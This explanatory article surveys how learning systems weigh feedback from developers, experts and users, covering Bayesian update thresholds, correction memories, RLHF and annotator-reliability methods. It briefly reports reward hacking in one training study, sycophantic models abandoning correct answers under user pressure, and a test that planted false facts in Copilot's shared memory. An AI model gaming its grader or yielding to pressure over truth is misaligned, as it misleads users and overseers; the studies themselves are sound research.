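# How much a learning system should trust feedback from developers, experts and users, from development to large-scale deployment

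## What it means to trust feedback, and what changes between stages

Many machine-learning systems go on learning from people after their first training. Someone rates an answer, rewrites a line of code, labels an image or tells a chatbot that it has a date wrong, and the system, or the team that runs it, can change something in response. Feedback, in this wide sense, is anything a person does or says about a system's output that the system could learn from. Some of it is mistaken, and a system that already gets most things right can lose by accepting it. How much to trust a piece of feedback therefore depends on how likely the person is to be right, how likely the system was to be right already, and what a mistaken change would cost. (How far people should trust the system is a separate question with its own literature.)

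### Sources and stages

Development tools already sort feedback by who gives it. Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, a guide to the company's software for recording and testing AI applications, describes three sources of feedback. Developers annotate records of the application's runs as they build it. Domain experts, who know the subject but may know nothing about software, define what a good response looks like. End users mostly show where the live application goes wrong. An older version of the guide, *Human feedback*, assigns developers' notes to development and users' reactions to production.

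Many products also pass through a limited release, in which chosen experts or testers try the system before the public does. This makes three stages: development, which involves only the builders; limited release; and large-scale deployment to the public. The sources of feedback match these stages only loosely, since experts often keep working after launch. In Databricks' *10-minute demo*, a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, and a developer scores the same answer 0.75 and notes what it left out. Experts then receive the record, judge the answer's accuracy and write the ideal response. The tutorial ranks the experts' judgment highest, stating that "only domain experts can confirm if there's truly a problem".

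This is a software vendor's working rule, and the tutorial offers no measurements to support it. It also holds only for some questions. A cardiologist can judge a drug dose better than a user can, but the user knows better whether an explanation was too long for her. Reliability, the probability that a source's feedback is right, therefore has to be defined for each combination of source and kind of question.

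### Forms of feedback

Databricks separates judgements of an application's output from "expectations", its term for the answers the application should have produced. An expectation carries much more information than "wrong" when a question has many possible answers, since ruling out one of a thousand still leaves 999. When there are only two possible answers, "wrong" already identifies the right one. Labels have this two-answer form by design, because a label is a person's answer to a fixed question such as "safe or unsafe?"

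Microsoft's design guidance lists thumbs up or down, five-star scales, short questionnaires and free-text boxes as the usual ways to ask users for feedback. Microsoft also warns of reporting bias, because users with moderate views often give no feedback. The ratings a team receives may therefore come mostly from users who are very pleased or very angry.

Products also collect implicit feedback, which is behaviour interpreted as a judgement, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or leaving. It is plentiful but hard to interpret. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, points out that someone who interacts with an item may be trying to dismiss it, or may be only briefly curious. Even a deliberate signal can be ambiguous, and the guidebook suggests letting it affect the model less when it could mean anything from "this is OK" to "only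 this from now on".

### Where feedback goes

Every update has a scope, the set of people it affects. If the scope is too wide, the update imposes one person's preference on others, and if it is too narrow, the next user has to report the same mistake. Each update also needs a duration. Qingyao Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, argues that an AI agent's decisions about what to keep, what to discard and how to use what it keeps largely determine whether it improves with experience or repeats its mistakes. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that classifies each correction as task-temporary, scenario-specific or long-term before storing it, so that "keep it short, I'm in a hurry" does not become a permanent rule.

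The narrowest destination for feedback is a memory for one user. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has both this and a shared memory. According to GitHub's documentation, a user's preferences apply only to that user's sessions, while facts about a repository (a project's common store of code) reach everyone who uses the memory feature there. Shared facts can originate only from people with write access to the repository. Copilot checks each fact against the current code before using it and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and repository owners can delete entries by hand. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's requests for permission to save an entry now show whether only the user or all contributors will see it.

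Shared memory can greatly improve a system's performance. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports an experiment in which researchers gave a data-query assistant its users' past conversations, keeping only those that a language model judged helpful. The assistant's test score rose from 2.5% to over 50%, and it needed just 62 records to pass the 33.0% achieved with expert-written instructions. But memory can also carry mistakes from one run into later ones. The same researchers have seen agents cite incorrect notebooks from earlier runs, then reuse the results with even more confidence.

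Finally, feedback can change the model itself. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classifies the ways practitioners turn an expert's remarks into changes to the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) or the space of models that training searches. The paper leaves open how to combine feedback from experts who contradict one another.

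For today's language models the standard route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the language model, so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The usual reward model gives every answer a hidden score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

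1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. This formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around one common scale and has no term for mistakes they share, so those mistakes become part of the scores. No one can later find one rater's contribution in the weights and delete it, as a repository owner can delete a memory.

### Random error, shared error and deliberate falsehood

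People misread questions and press the wrong button. When these errors are independent, adding more raters reduces their effect. If each rater is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question, the majority answer from nine raters is right 73% of the time, and from 101 raters about 98%.

When most people make an error in the same direction, collecting more feedback doesn't correct it and only makes a developer more confident in the wrong result. A preference for agreement appears to be one such error. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model several sets of instructions and tested the resulting assistants on factual questions while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. The assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model with no special instructions. Yet in two studies with about 400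 people in all, who discussed policy questions or asked for comments on emails, participants rated the accuracy-first assistant less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. This shows that approval can favour the assistant that gives way more easily, although the studies don't show people marking down particular true statements, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different conversations. In an earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers, which told them what they wanted to hear, about 9% higher than that of other answers.

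Some feedback is deliberately false. Averaging fails to correct for it because a liar can also choose how many times to vote. Checking feedback against something other than people can work better. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) describes planting false facts in the shared memory, with citations to irrelevant or non-existent lines of code. In every test case, the agents followed the citations, found the contradiction and stored a corrected version. These false facts were fairly easy to catch, and one with a plausible citation would be a harder test. The method also needs code to check against, so it can't verify a complaint about tone or taste.

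### How far a correction should move the system

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system is 95% sure of its own. The odds in its favour are 19 to 1. This is the prior, the system's confidence before the feedback arrives. Now a source says that the answer is wrong. A source of reliability r says so with probability r if the system is wrong, and with probability 1 − r if the system is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the correction by the ratio of the two:

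odds that the correction is right = (1/19) × r/(1 − r).

When a source that is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) contradicts a system that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the odds that the source is right are 9 to 19. That is a probability of 9/28, or 32%, so the system is still more likely to be right. In general, a single source that disagrees with the system is more likely to be right only if its reliability exceeds the system's own confidence. When several independent sources agree, their ratios multiply.

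| Who says the answer is wrong | Combined ratio | Probability that the correction is right |
|---|---|---|
| One source, reliability 0.9 | 9 | 32% |
| One source, reliability 0.99 | 99 | 84% |
| Two independent sources, 0.9 each | 81 | 81% |
| Eight independent sources, 0.6 each | 25.6 | 57% |
| Eight sources repeating one 0.6 source | 1.5 | 7% |

Eight mediocre sources are just enough; with seven, the probability that the correction is right would be only 47%. But this result comes from raising 1.5 to the eighth power, which assumes that each person judged independently. If seven of them copied the eighth, say from a forum post, the team still sees eight complaints but has only one independent judgement. The ratio then falls back to 1.5 and the probability to 7%.

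Real crowds lie somewhere between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for language models used as judges, with a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges make errors with an average correlation c, they carry the information of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent votes. That is k when c is zero and 1 when c is one. Nine models from seven model families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, had an average correlation of 0.391 and so amounted to about 2.2 votes. On the items where all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. No number of such judges could exceed about 2.6 votes. Put eight sources of reliability 0.6 into the formula with that correlation and they count for about 2.1, which as a rough estimate gives the correction a probability of 11%. Kohli's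 judges were machines, and human raters may be less alike, but a team that multiplies ratios without knowing the correlation is guessing. *JABER* (2026) describes a method for data labelling that keeps both explanations of agreement open, a correct label and a shared bias, and uses the balance between them to choose whether to pay for more review.

All of this assumes that r is known. In practice, a team has to estimate it, which is hardest when they never learn the true answers.

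Language models do not reliably carry out this calculation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, two-answer questions about the latitude of cities. They then showed it advice, supposedly from another model, and stated the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants. At a stated accuracy of 60%, it switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.92, although it should have switched only when its confidence was below 0.60. When its first answer was visible, it kept that answer too often, and opposing advice changed its choice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Because no human user was involved, a tendency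 to flatter users cannot fully explain the overreaction.

How much to trust feedback depends on its content as well as its source. If people ask "are you sure?" as often about right answers as about wrong ones, the question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the system's confidence. A reference note can be checked on its merits, whoever supplies it. Ma, Zou and colleagues compared these two kinds of feedback on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). When a user merely named a wrong answer and asked whether the models were sure, three of them abandoned between 50% and 74% of their correct answers, and the fourth abandoned 17%. Given a note with real evidence, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. Training them to withstand pressure often made them worse at correcting errors when given evidence. In the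 worst case reported, yielding to pressure fell by 33 points and correction on evidence fell by about 50. Making a model more stubborn in general is therefore a poor substitute for training it to weigh each correction.

### When to act on a correction

A probability does not settle whether to update. Let b be the gain from a right update and h the harm from a wrong one, both measured against leaving the system alone. If the correction is right with probability p, updating gains pb on average and loses (1 − p)h. It pays when

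p > h / (b + h).

If a wrong update does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the team should apply the correction from the source of reliability 0.99, which is 84% likely to be right. If a wrong update does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%, and the team should refuse the same correction. With a prior of 95% against the correction, a single source would need a reliability above 0.994 to meet that threshold. The team can keep a refused correction on file, since agreement from a second independent source of reliability 0.99 would raise its probability of being right to 99.8%.

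*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses thresholds of this kind to improve a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. The system turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules and applies a rule only when its confidence in that rule passes a threshold. Developers can set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them, which is useful because a wrongly allowed action can leak a secret, while a wrongly refused one blocks legitimate work. The confidence is a deliberately low estimate of the rule's accuracy, and it rises as supporting reports accumulate. For example, if the estimate were set so that the true accuracy exceeds it with 95% probability, a rule with no reports against it would need four supporting reports to pass a threshold of 0.5 and 28 to pass 0.9.

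In simulated deployments, the guardrail without learning scored 0.818 on a scale from 0 to 1. With LiSA it scored 0.962 when every report was correct, 0.933 when 10% were wrong and 0.917 when 20% were wrong. Without the confidence check, the score with 20% wrong fell to 0.854. The errors were random and independent, so these figures show resistance to the kind of error that averaging already handles. The test would be much harder if the 20% of reports were all wrong about the same thing.

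A product does not need a higher threshold just because a mistake would reach millions of users. An update that reaches N users multiplies both the harm of a wrong change and the gain from a right one by N, so N cancels out of the fraction that sets the threshold.

Harm that is hard to notice or undo raises the threshold. Suppose a right update brings one unit of benefit a day for thirty days, and a wrong one does one unit of harm a day until someone removes it. If the team catches mistakes within three days, h is 3, b is 30, and the threshold is 9%. If nobody notices for the full thirty days, the threshold is 50%. If the wrong update exposes private data, which deletion can't undo, and does 270 units of harm, the threshold is 90%. Giving each memory an owner, a source and an expiry date makes mistakes easier to undo, which lowers h and lets the system learn from weaker evidence. Wide release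 gives more users the chance to report a fault, but a change that makes each conversation slightly worse may show up only in statistics that the team doesn't collect.

Reach also affects the reliability side of the inequality, because a system with a large audience is worth attacking. If one report in ten comes from someone who always lies and the rest come from honest people with a reliability of 0.99, overall reliability falls to 0.89, and the probability that the correction is right drops from 84% to 30%.

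The prior also changes, usually because the system has had more training and testing by the time of a public launch. If the system is 99% confident instead of 95%, the source of reliability 0.99 raises the probability that the correction is right to only 50%. Google PAIR similarly tells designers that each further piece of feedback from a user is likely to change the model less. The stronger prior is justified only on the kinds of question where the system has proved accurate. A mature system may be only 50% confident about yesterday's news or one person's taste in prose, in which case a correction from a single source of reliability 0.9 is 90% likely to be right.

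## One trusted teacher: a question-answering system that stores corrections

In the simplest arrangement, one person gives all the feedback and the designers assume that this person is right. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, built a system called TeachMe on that assumption in 2022. The system answered science questions with a language model whose 11 billion weights stayed fixed, and it stored everything a teacher contributed in a list of English sentences. The model was small and error-prone by 2026 standards, but the case is still instructive because *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) traced corrections from the teacher's remark to the later answer and counted where they failed.

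### From a wrong answer to a stored fact

TeachMe first turned each possible answer into a statement, such as "a magnet can attract a penny", and then looked for a short argument for it, typically two facts from which the statement follows. The model that wrote these arguments also scored them. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) had trained it in *Entailer* to score, from 0 to 1, the truth of each fact and the validity of the step from facts to conclusion. An argument's overall score was the product of these scores, so two facts at 0.9 and an inference at 0.9 gave 0.73. TeachMe returned the answer with the highest-scoring argument and showed that argument with it.

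A teacher who disagreed with an answer could therefore look for the incorrect fact behind it. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe uses this fact in its next attempt but still answers yes, this time because "a magnet can attract copper". The user can now see the underlying mistake and marks that statement as false, and TeachMe changes its answer to no.

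TeachMe stores two sentences in its memory, that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the second sentence and answers correctly on the first try. If the user had only marked the original answer as wrong, the memory would have held only something about pennies, which would not help with pans.

### How far a correction outranked existing knowledge

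For each new question, a keyword search retrieved up to five sentences from the memory. TeachMe gave these to the model as context, which made the model more likely to use them. For each possible answer, it also forced the model to write one argument beginning with each retrieved sentence, plus one whose opening the model chose. A question with four possible answers and five retrieved sentences therefore produced 24 arguments, 20 of which began with something the teacher had said.

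This guaranteed that the system would consider the teacher's facts, but not that it would base its answer on them. Every argument was scored the same way, and no rule required the scorer to treat a teacher's fact as true. One test question asked what a plant needs in order to benefit from a rainstorm. The right answer was xylem, the tissue that carries water up from the roots. The search found that fact in memory, and the model built a valid argument from it, but the scorer gave the fact only 0.045. Because the scores were multiplied together, the whole argument could score no higher than that, and a bad argument for "dirt" scored higher. The only thing a teacher could be sure of enforcing was a block on a particular inference.

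The designers could have made the system trust its teacher fully by fixing the score of every stored fact at 1, but their count of failures suggests that this would have helped little. Of the 50 wrong answers they examined after teaching, only five came from bad scoring. In 27, the memory held the key fact but the search did not find it. In 12, the memory lacked the fact, and in the other six the model reasoned badly or did not use what the search had found.

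### What teaching achieved

Most of the testing used a simulated teacher. The questions came from two existing datasets, OBQA and QuaRTz, whose human authors had marked the most important fact behind each answer. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, which happened about 30% of the time, the simulation added that fact to the memory. The researchers then stopped teaching and tested TeachMe on new questions. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on 500 OBQA questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on 557 from QuaRTz. Adding the key facts for all the training questions, including those TeachMe had answered correctly, would have raised accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

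Part of this gain only recovered accuracy that the model had lost by having to produce an argument. The model scored 75.2% on OBQA and 74.1% on QuaRTz when it answered directly, and the taught system scored 1.8 points higher on each dataset.

The researchers also recruited eight colleagues as real teachers. They chose 31 OBQA questions that depended on five scientific facts and that TeachMe found hard. Each colleague spent about 19 minutes teaching the system with five of the questions, one per fact. On the other 26, which the teachers never saw, average accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers (26 questions for each of eight teachers), 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The gain is larger than in the simulation partly because every hidden question depended on a fact the teacher had just worked on. A deployed system would get many questions unrelated to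 any earlier correction.

### Why true corrections broke right answers

One of the seven broken answers was to a question about which creature uses gills to breathe in water. TeachMe originally chose salmon, but a faulty argument for penguins scored almost as high. After teaching, the keyword search retrieved the true but irrelevant fact that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. Adding it to the context shifted the scores slightly and put penguins ahead. Irrelevant facts caused three of the seven failures. In the other four, the search found a relevant fact, but the model either did not use it or built a bad argument from it.

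The losses were heavier with the simulated teacher, which supplied only true facts. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report that 74 of the 500 OBQA answers changed from wrong to right. Since the number of right answers rose by only 22, from 363 to 385, about 52 others must have changed from right to wrong. At that rate, teaching does more harm than good if breaking a right answer matters more than 1.4 times as much as fixing a wrong one. Some of the fixes were also luck, since the researchers found that 12 in a sample of 50 rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent argument.

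A correction can also be relevant and true, yet wrong for the question at hand. British pennies minted since 1992 are copper-plated steel, which magnets do attract. The user's remark that a penny is made of copper is therefore true of some coins and misleading about others, and TeachMe's memory had no way to record the difference. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from databases. An agent is asked for people aged at least 18 and writes "age > 18", and a test confirms that "age >= 18" is better. If the agent later applies this correction to a request for people strictly over 18, it breaks a query that was already right. The paper's system therefore stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies, and trains a separate component to decide when to use no stored correction. In the paper's experiments, applying verified corrections to unsuitable tasks could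 reverse the benefit of having them.

Agents appear to misapply valid lessons at least as often as they follow wrong ones. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory, and used a language model to classify the causes. The agent had followed a wrong lesson in 70 cases, and had misused a valid lesson or applied it outside its scope in 86. Most of the remaining failures had no visible link to memory. The agent had drawn these lessons itself from earlier runs. With a reliable human teacher, fewer lessons would be wrong, and misapplication would probably account for a larger share of the harm.

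Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by linking each lesson to a record of the run it came from, so the agent could check what had happened before relying on the lesson. Failures on tasks the agent could solve without memory fell to 4.5%, from 6.5% with the same lessons but no records. In their experiments, running the agent again without memory turned 9.7% of its successes into failures, so some of TeachMe's 52 losses may have been due to chance rather than the stored facts.

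A record helps only if the agent consults it. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes 115 failures by coding agents that had memories of a project's history. The agents tended to reuse a remembered solution without reassessing it for the current task, and some kept following it after encountering conflicting evidence. Training feedback into a model's weights creates a similar problem, which *RLVF* (2024) calls overgeneralisation. Feedback meant for one kind of request also changes the answers to others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore requires the model to learn from a user's remark when a change should apply, as well as what to change.

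### Corrections that spread and corrections that conflict

In TeachMe, a correction could affect another answer only if the search retrieved it. In an earlier system, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), corrections could affect other answers more directly, through rules that linked answers. *BeliefBank* stored a model's yes-or-no answers to questions about 85 animals and plants, weighting each answer by the model's confidence in it. It also stored 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then looked for the set of answers that broke the least total weight of rules while overriding the model's original answers as little as possible.

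In a brief test, a person corrected every wrong entry after the first tenth of the questions, about six entries on average. By the end, the system's accuracy score and consistency were each two points higher than without the corrections, not counting the corrected entries. The gain took very little work, but the researchers call the result preliminary, and it depended on rules they had prepared and checked by hand.

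The same mechanism could spread mistakes. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice, have tails and show several other weak signs of being a cat. If a teacher's correction were one more weighted entry, enough weak evidence could overturn it in the same way. Giving the correction unlimited weight would be dangerous if the teacher were wrong. When BeliefBank gave the model the false statement that a poodle is not a mammal, the model abandoned its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

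TeachMe avoided this problem by assumption. It had one user at a time, dealt only with factual questions, and never held more than about 2,000 facts in memory. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a larger memory could contain contradictions, because a user may be inconsistent or have a different context in mind, and different users may disagree about the facts or hold different opinions. TeachMe had no way to detect or settle such conflicts. The researchers note that Wikipedia has mechanisms for this, but leave building them into a system like TeachMe to later work.

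### What changes when the system knows more

TeachMe got about a quarter of its test questions wrong, so a teacher had many errors to correct. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried expert feedback on two more capable models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Neither task has an answer key. A larger Claude model stood in for a human expert, whose time is too scarce to judge every output, and gave each piece a detailed critique and a score out of 100.

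During reinforcement learning, a second copy of the small model graded the writing in place of the expert. After a few hundred training steps, this substitute's scores typically kept rising while the expert's began to fall. This is reward hacking, because the writing model was raising its score without writing better. To correct it, Ye and Benton collected new feedback from the expert and used it to improve the substitute. They compared each method with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. The table gives the share of direct training's improvement that each method achieved with fewer expert gradings.

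| Who graded the writing during training | Qwen3-8B, short stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The small model, with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| The small model, following a marking guide drawn from expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| The small model, after training on the expert's written feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

The marking guide helped Qwen considerably but did not help Haiku. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance, since Haiku was already a much better grader without the guide. Haiku still had something to learn from the expert that the one-page guide did not convey, because training on the expert's critiques recovered the whole improvement with a tenth of the expert gradings.

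The comparison is also imperfect because the two models had different tasks and different experts, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. They measured success by the expert's own scores, which assumes a trustworthy teacher, as in TeachMe. The study therefore cannot show when a model would have been right not to follow the expert.

The experiments show that even a trusted expert's feedback can go out of date. When the researchers restarted training with a substitute that had learned only from critiques of Qwen's earliest stories, they could not recover the full improvement, but they could with substitutes that had also learned from critiques of later stories. The early critiques were still correct about the stories they covered, but they described faults from before Qwen's writing improved.

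A fairer test of how a model's strength matters would give strong and weak models the same corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) came close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of the fix. The explanation raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%, and the larger model's from 86.3% to 95.6%. The larger model gained far fewer percentage points, but its failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%, while the smaller model's fell by about three-fifths. The stronger model therefore needed corrections less often and used them at least as well.

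General ability also doesn't give a model knowledge it never had the chance to acquire, such as a particular bank's rules. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a present-day relative of TeachMe, a fixed model with a memory of corrections, on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. After each failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and stored a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5, a far stronger model than TeachMe's, raised its average success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each task came up four times, so part of the gain came from remembering the solution to the same task, and the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

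In Bayesian terms, a good record justifies some resistance to correction, but models do not reliably resist for that reason. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models up to ten attempts at each problem, with hints from another model that had the correct answer. All of them stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the hints made possible. The researchers classified the remaining errors of two Claude models and found that between 63% and 100% were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. In their tests, a model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would eventually correct that answer.

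The system's own judgement also can't easily sort good corrections from bad ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with the user's help, and had a still stronger model compare the fixed and unfixed answers. It chose the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time. On complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, although the automatic check of which answers were fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators there. TeachMe's scorer made the same kind of mistake when it gave the true fact about xylem a score of 0.045. A model that lacks the knowledge to correct itself often can't recognise the right correction, so a team that lets the model reject its teacher's corrections will lose some of those it most needs.

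## Several experts who disagree: estimating whom to believe

TeachMe had one user at a time, so no second teacher could contradict the first. Suppose instead that three experts answer a question with two possible answers. Two of them, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, choose A, and the third, with a reliability of 0.9, chooses B. If they judge independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule compares the answers by multiplying their supporters' odds of being right. This gives 0.7/0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = 3.5 for A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for B. The odds are 9 to 3.5 in favour of B, so B has a 72% probability of being correct even though two of the three experts chose A.

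The hard part is finding the three reliabilities without an answer key.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts by estimating the true answers, for instance by majority vote, and scores each expert against those estimates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to experts who scored well, and repeats the scoring and reweighting until the results stop changing.

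Suppose three experts each answer the same 100 questions. All three agree on 39 of them. The first expert disagrees with both others on 15, the second on 19 and the third on 27. Independent experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce these counts on average. Measured against the majority, the first expert scores 85%, the second 81% and the third 73%. These scores overstate the reliability of the two weaker experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. After many rounds of reweighting, the estimates settle at 90%, 70% and 60%. On the 15 questions where the first expert disagrees with both others, the method now uses the first expert's answer, which should be right on about 11 of them, whereas the majority would have been right on about four.

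We can estimate how reliable each expert is from how often each pair agrees. Here the first and second agree on 66 questions, the first and third on 58, and the second and third on 54. Someone who guessed at random would agree with everybody about half the time, so the expert who agrees most with the others probably knows the most. If all three do better than chance, the three rates of agreement are enough to calculate each expert's reliability.

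The full method keeps a small table for each expert, showing how often that person gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true. The table can reveal an expert who is accurate on clear cases but calls too many close ones a tie.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to data of the kind used to train chatbots. In one dataset, 227 annotators had compared 10,461 pairs of answers for helpfulness. The annotators' estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. The researchers dropped the ties and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. A small Llama model trained this way won 46.6% of its contests with an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult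 requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. A small Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the same change, so the benefit was modest and did not appear everywhere.

All of this requires a record of who gave each label. A second dataset did not include names, so the researchers had to treat everyone listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on.

### Giving newcomers a base level of trust

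A few of the 227 annotators had estimated reliabilities below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled very few items. An expert who gets the first two questions wrong may still be reliable, but a method that relies only on the record so far will give those two errors too much weight.

A system described by Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, deals with this by starting each person at a base level of trust. Several trainers watch a software agent learn a task and say whether each action was the best one available. If a is the base level, and a trainer has s pieces of supporting evidence and f pieces against, then

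trust = (s + 2a) / (s + f + 2).

The base level therefore counts as much as two pieces of evidence. With a = 0.5, a newcomer starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after one success, whereas the raw success rate would be 1. Eight successes and two failures give 0.75. Eighty successes and twenty failures give 0.79, and the base level then hardly matters. A team can set a higher base level if it has good reason to trust a newcomer, such as a relevant qualification.

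Here too the correct answers are unknown, so the system has to judge trainers by the group's own decisions. Suppose three newcomers judge an action and two of them approve. Bayes' rule can't help yet, because a trust of 0.5 gives every vote a ratio of 1. The system therefore starts with a vote weighted by trust, which gives approval two-thirds of the total and disapproval one-third. It counts the difference, one-third, as evidence for the two who approved and against the dissenter. Trust in the two rises to 0.57, and trust in the dissenter falls to 0.43. A unanimous decision would have raised trust in all three to 0.67.

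As evidence accumulates, the system shifts from the weighted vote to Bayes' rule, and one trainer can then outweigh the majority. In the earlier example, the three trainers had trust of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the first disagrees with the other two and each has 18 pieces of evidence, the system gives Bayes' rule nine-tenths of the weight and puts the probability of the first trainer's answer at 69%. That trainer's trust rises very slightly, and the other two drop to about 0.69 and 0.59.

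In simulations with 50 trainers, about five of whom answered each question, this combination was almost always more accurate than voting or Bayes' rule alone. Simple voting did slightly better when all the trainers had the same reliability and it was below 0.75, because there were no differences between them to find. Guo and colleagues also compared a system that consulted the trainers after every action with one that reused old answers and asked again mainly when it was unsure. Asking after every action took roughly ten times as much feedback, yet it trained a worse agent when the trainers' average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, apparently because new wrong answers displaced earlier right ones.

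### Learning expertise while training the model

The Dawid-Skene method needs several people to label the same items. Many teams can afford only one label per item, and then the annotators never contradict each other directly. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get round this by using the language model in training as the point of comparison. Their method gives each annotator one expertise number, β, between 0 and 1. If a question has K possible answers, the probability that the annotator chooses answer y is

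β × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − β)/K.

An annotator with β = 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Suppose the model gives one of four answers a probability of 90%. An annotator with β = 0.8 should choose that answer 77% of the time, and one with β = 0 only 25%. Training adjusts the model's weights and each annotator's β together to maximize the probability of the labels people gave. When an annotator with a low β contradicts the model, a random guess explains the label, so the model changes very little.

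The researchers tested this with three simulated annotators who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. These accuracies differ from β because a person who guesses is sometimes right. On a question with four possible answers, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a β of 0.87. The table converts each accuracy to β and compares it with the value the method learned.

| Questions (possible answers) | β matching 90% accuracy | β learned | β matching 50% accuracy | β learned |
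|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science (4) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| OBQA, elementary science (4) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RiddleSense, riddles (5) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| PubMedQA, medical research (3) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| PIQA, everyday physics (2) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

The method always ranked the three annotators correctly. On OBQA and RiddleSense, its estimates were also close to the correct values, but on ARC and PubMedQA it greatly overrated the middling annotator. On PIQA, where each question has two answer choices, it badly underrated the best annotator, at only 0.30. With one good annotator and two bad ones, it gave the good one 0.28.

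Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the two parts of the equation are hardest to tell apart when there are only two answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 100% and β is 0.6, the equation predicts a right label 80% of the time. It predicts the same if the model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and β is 1. A team can't tell from the labels alone whether the uncertainty comes from the annotator or the model, so it should not read β as an accuracy score on yes-or-no questions.

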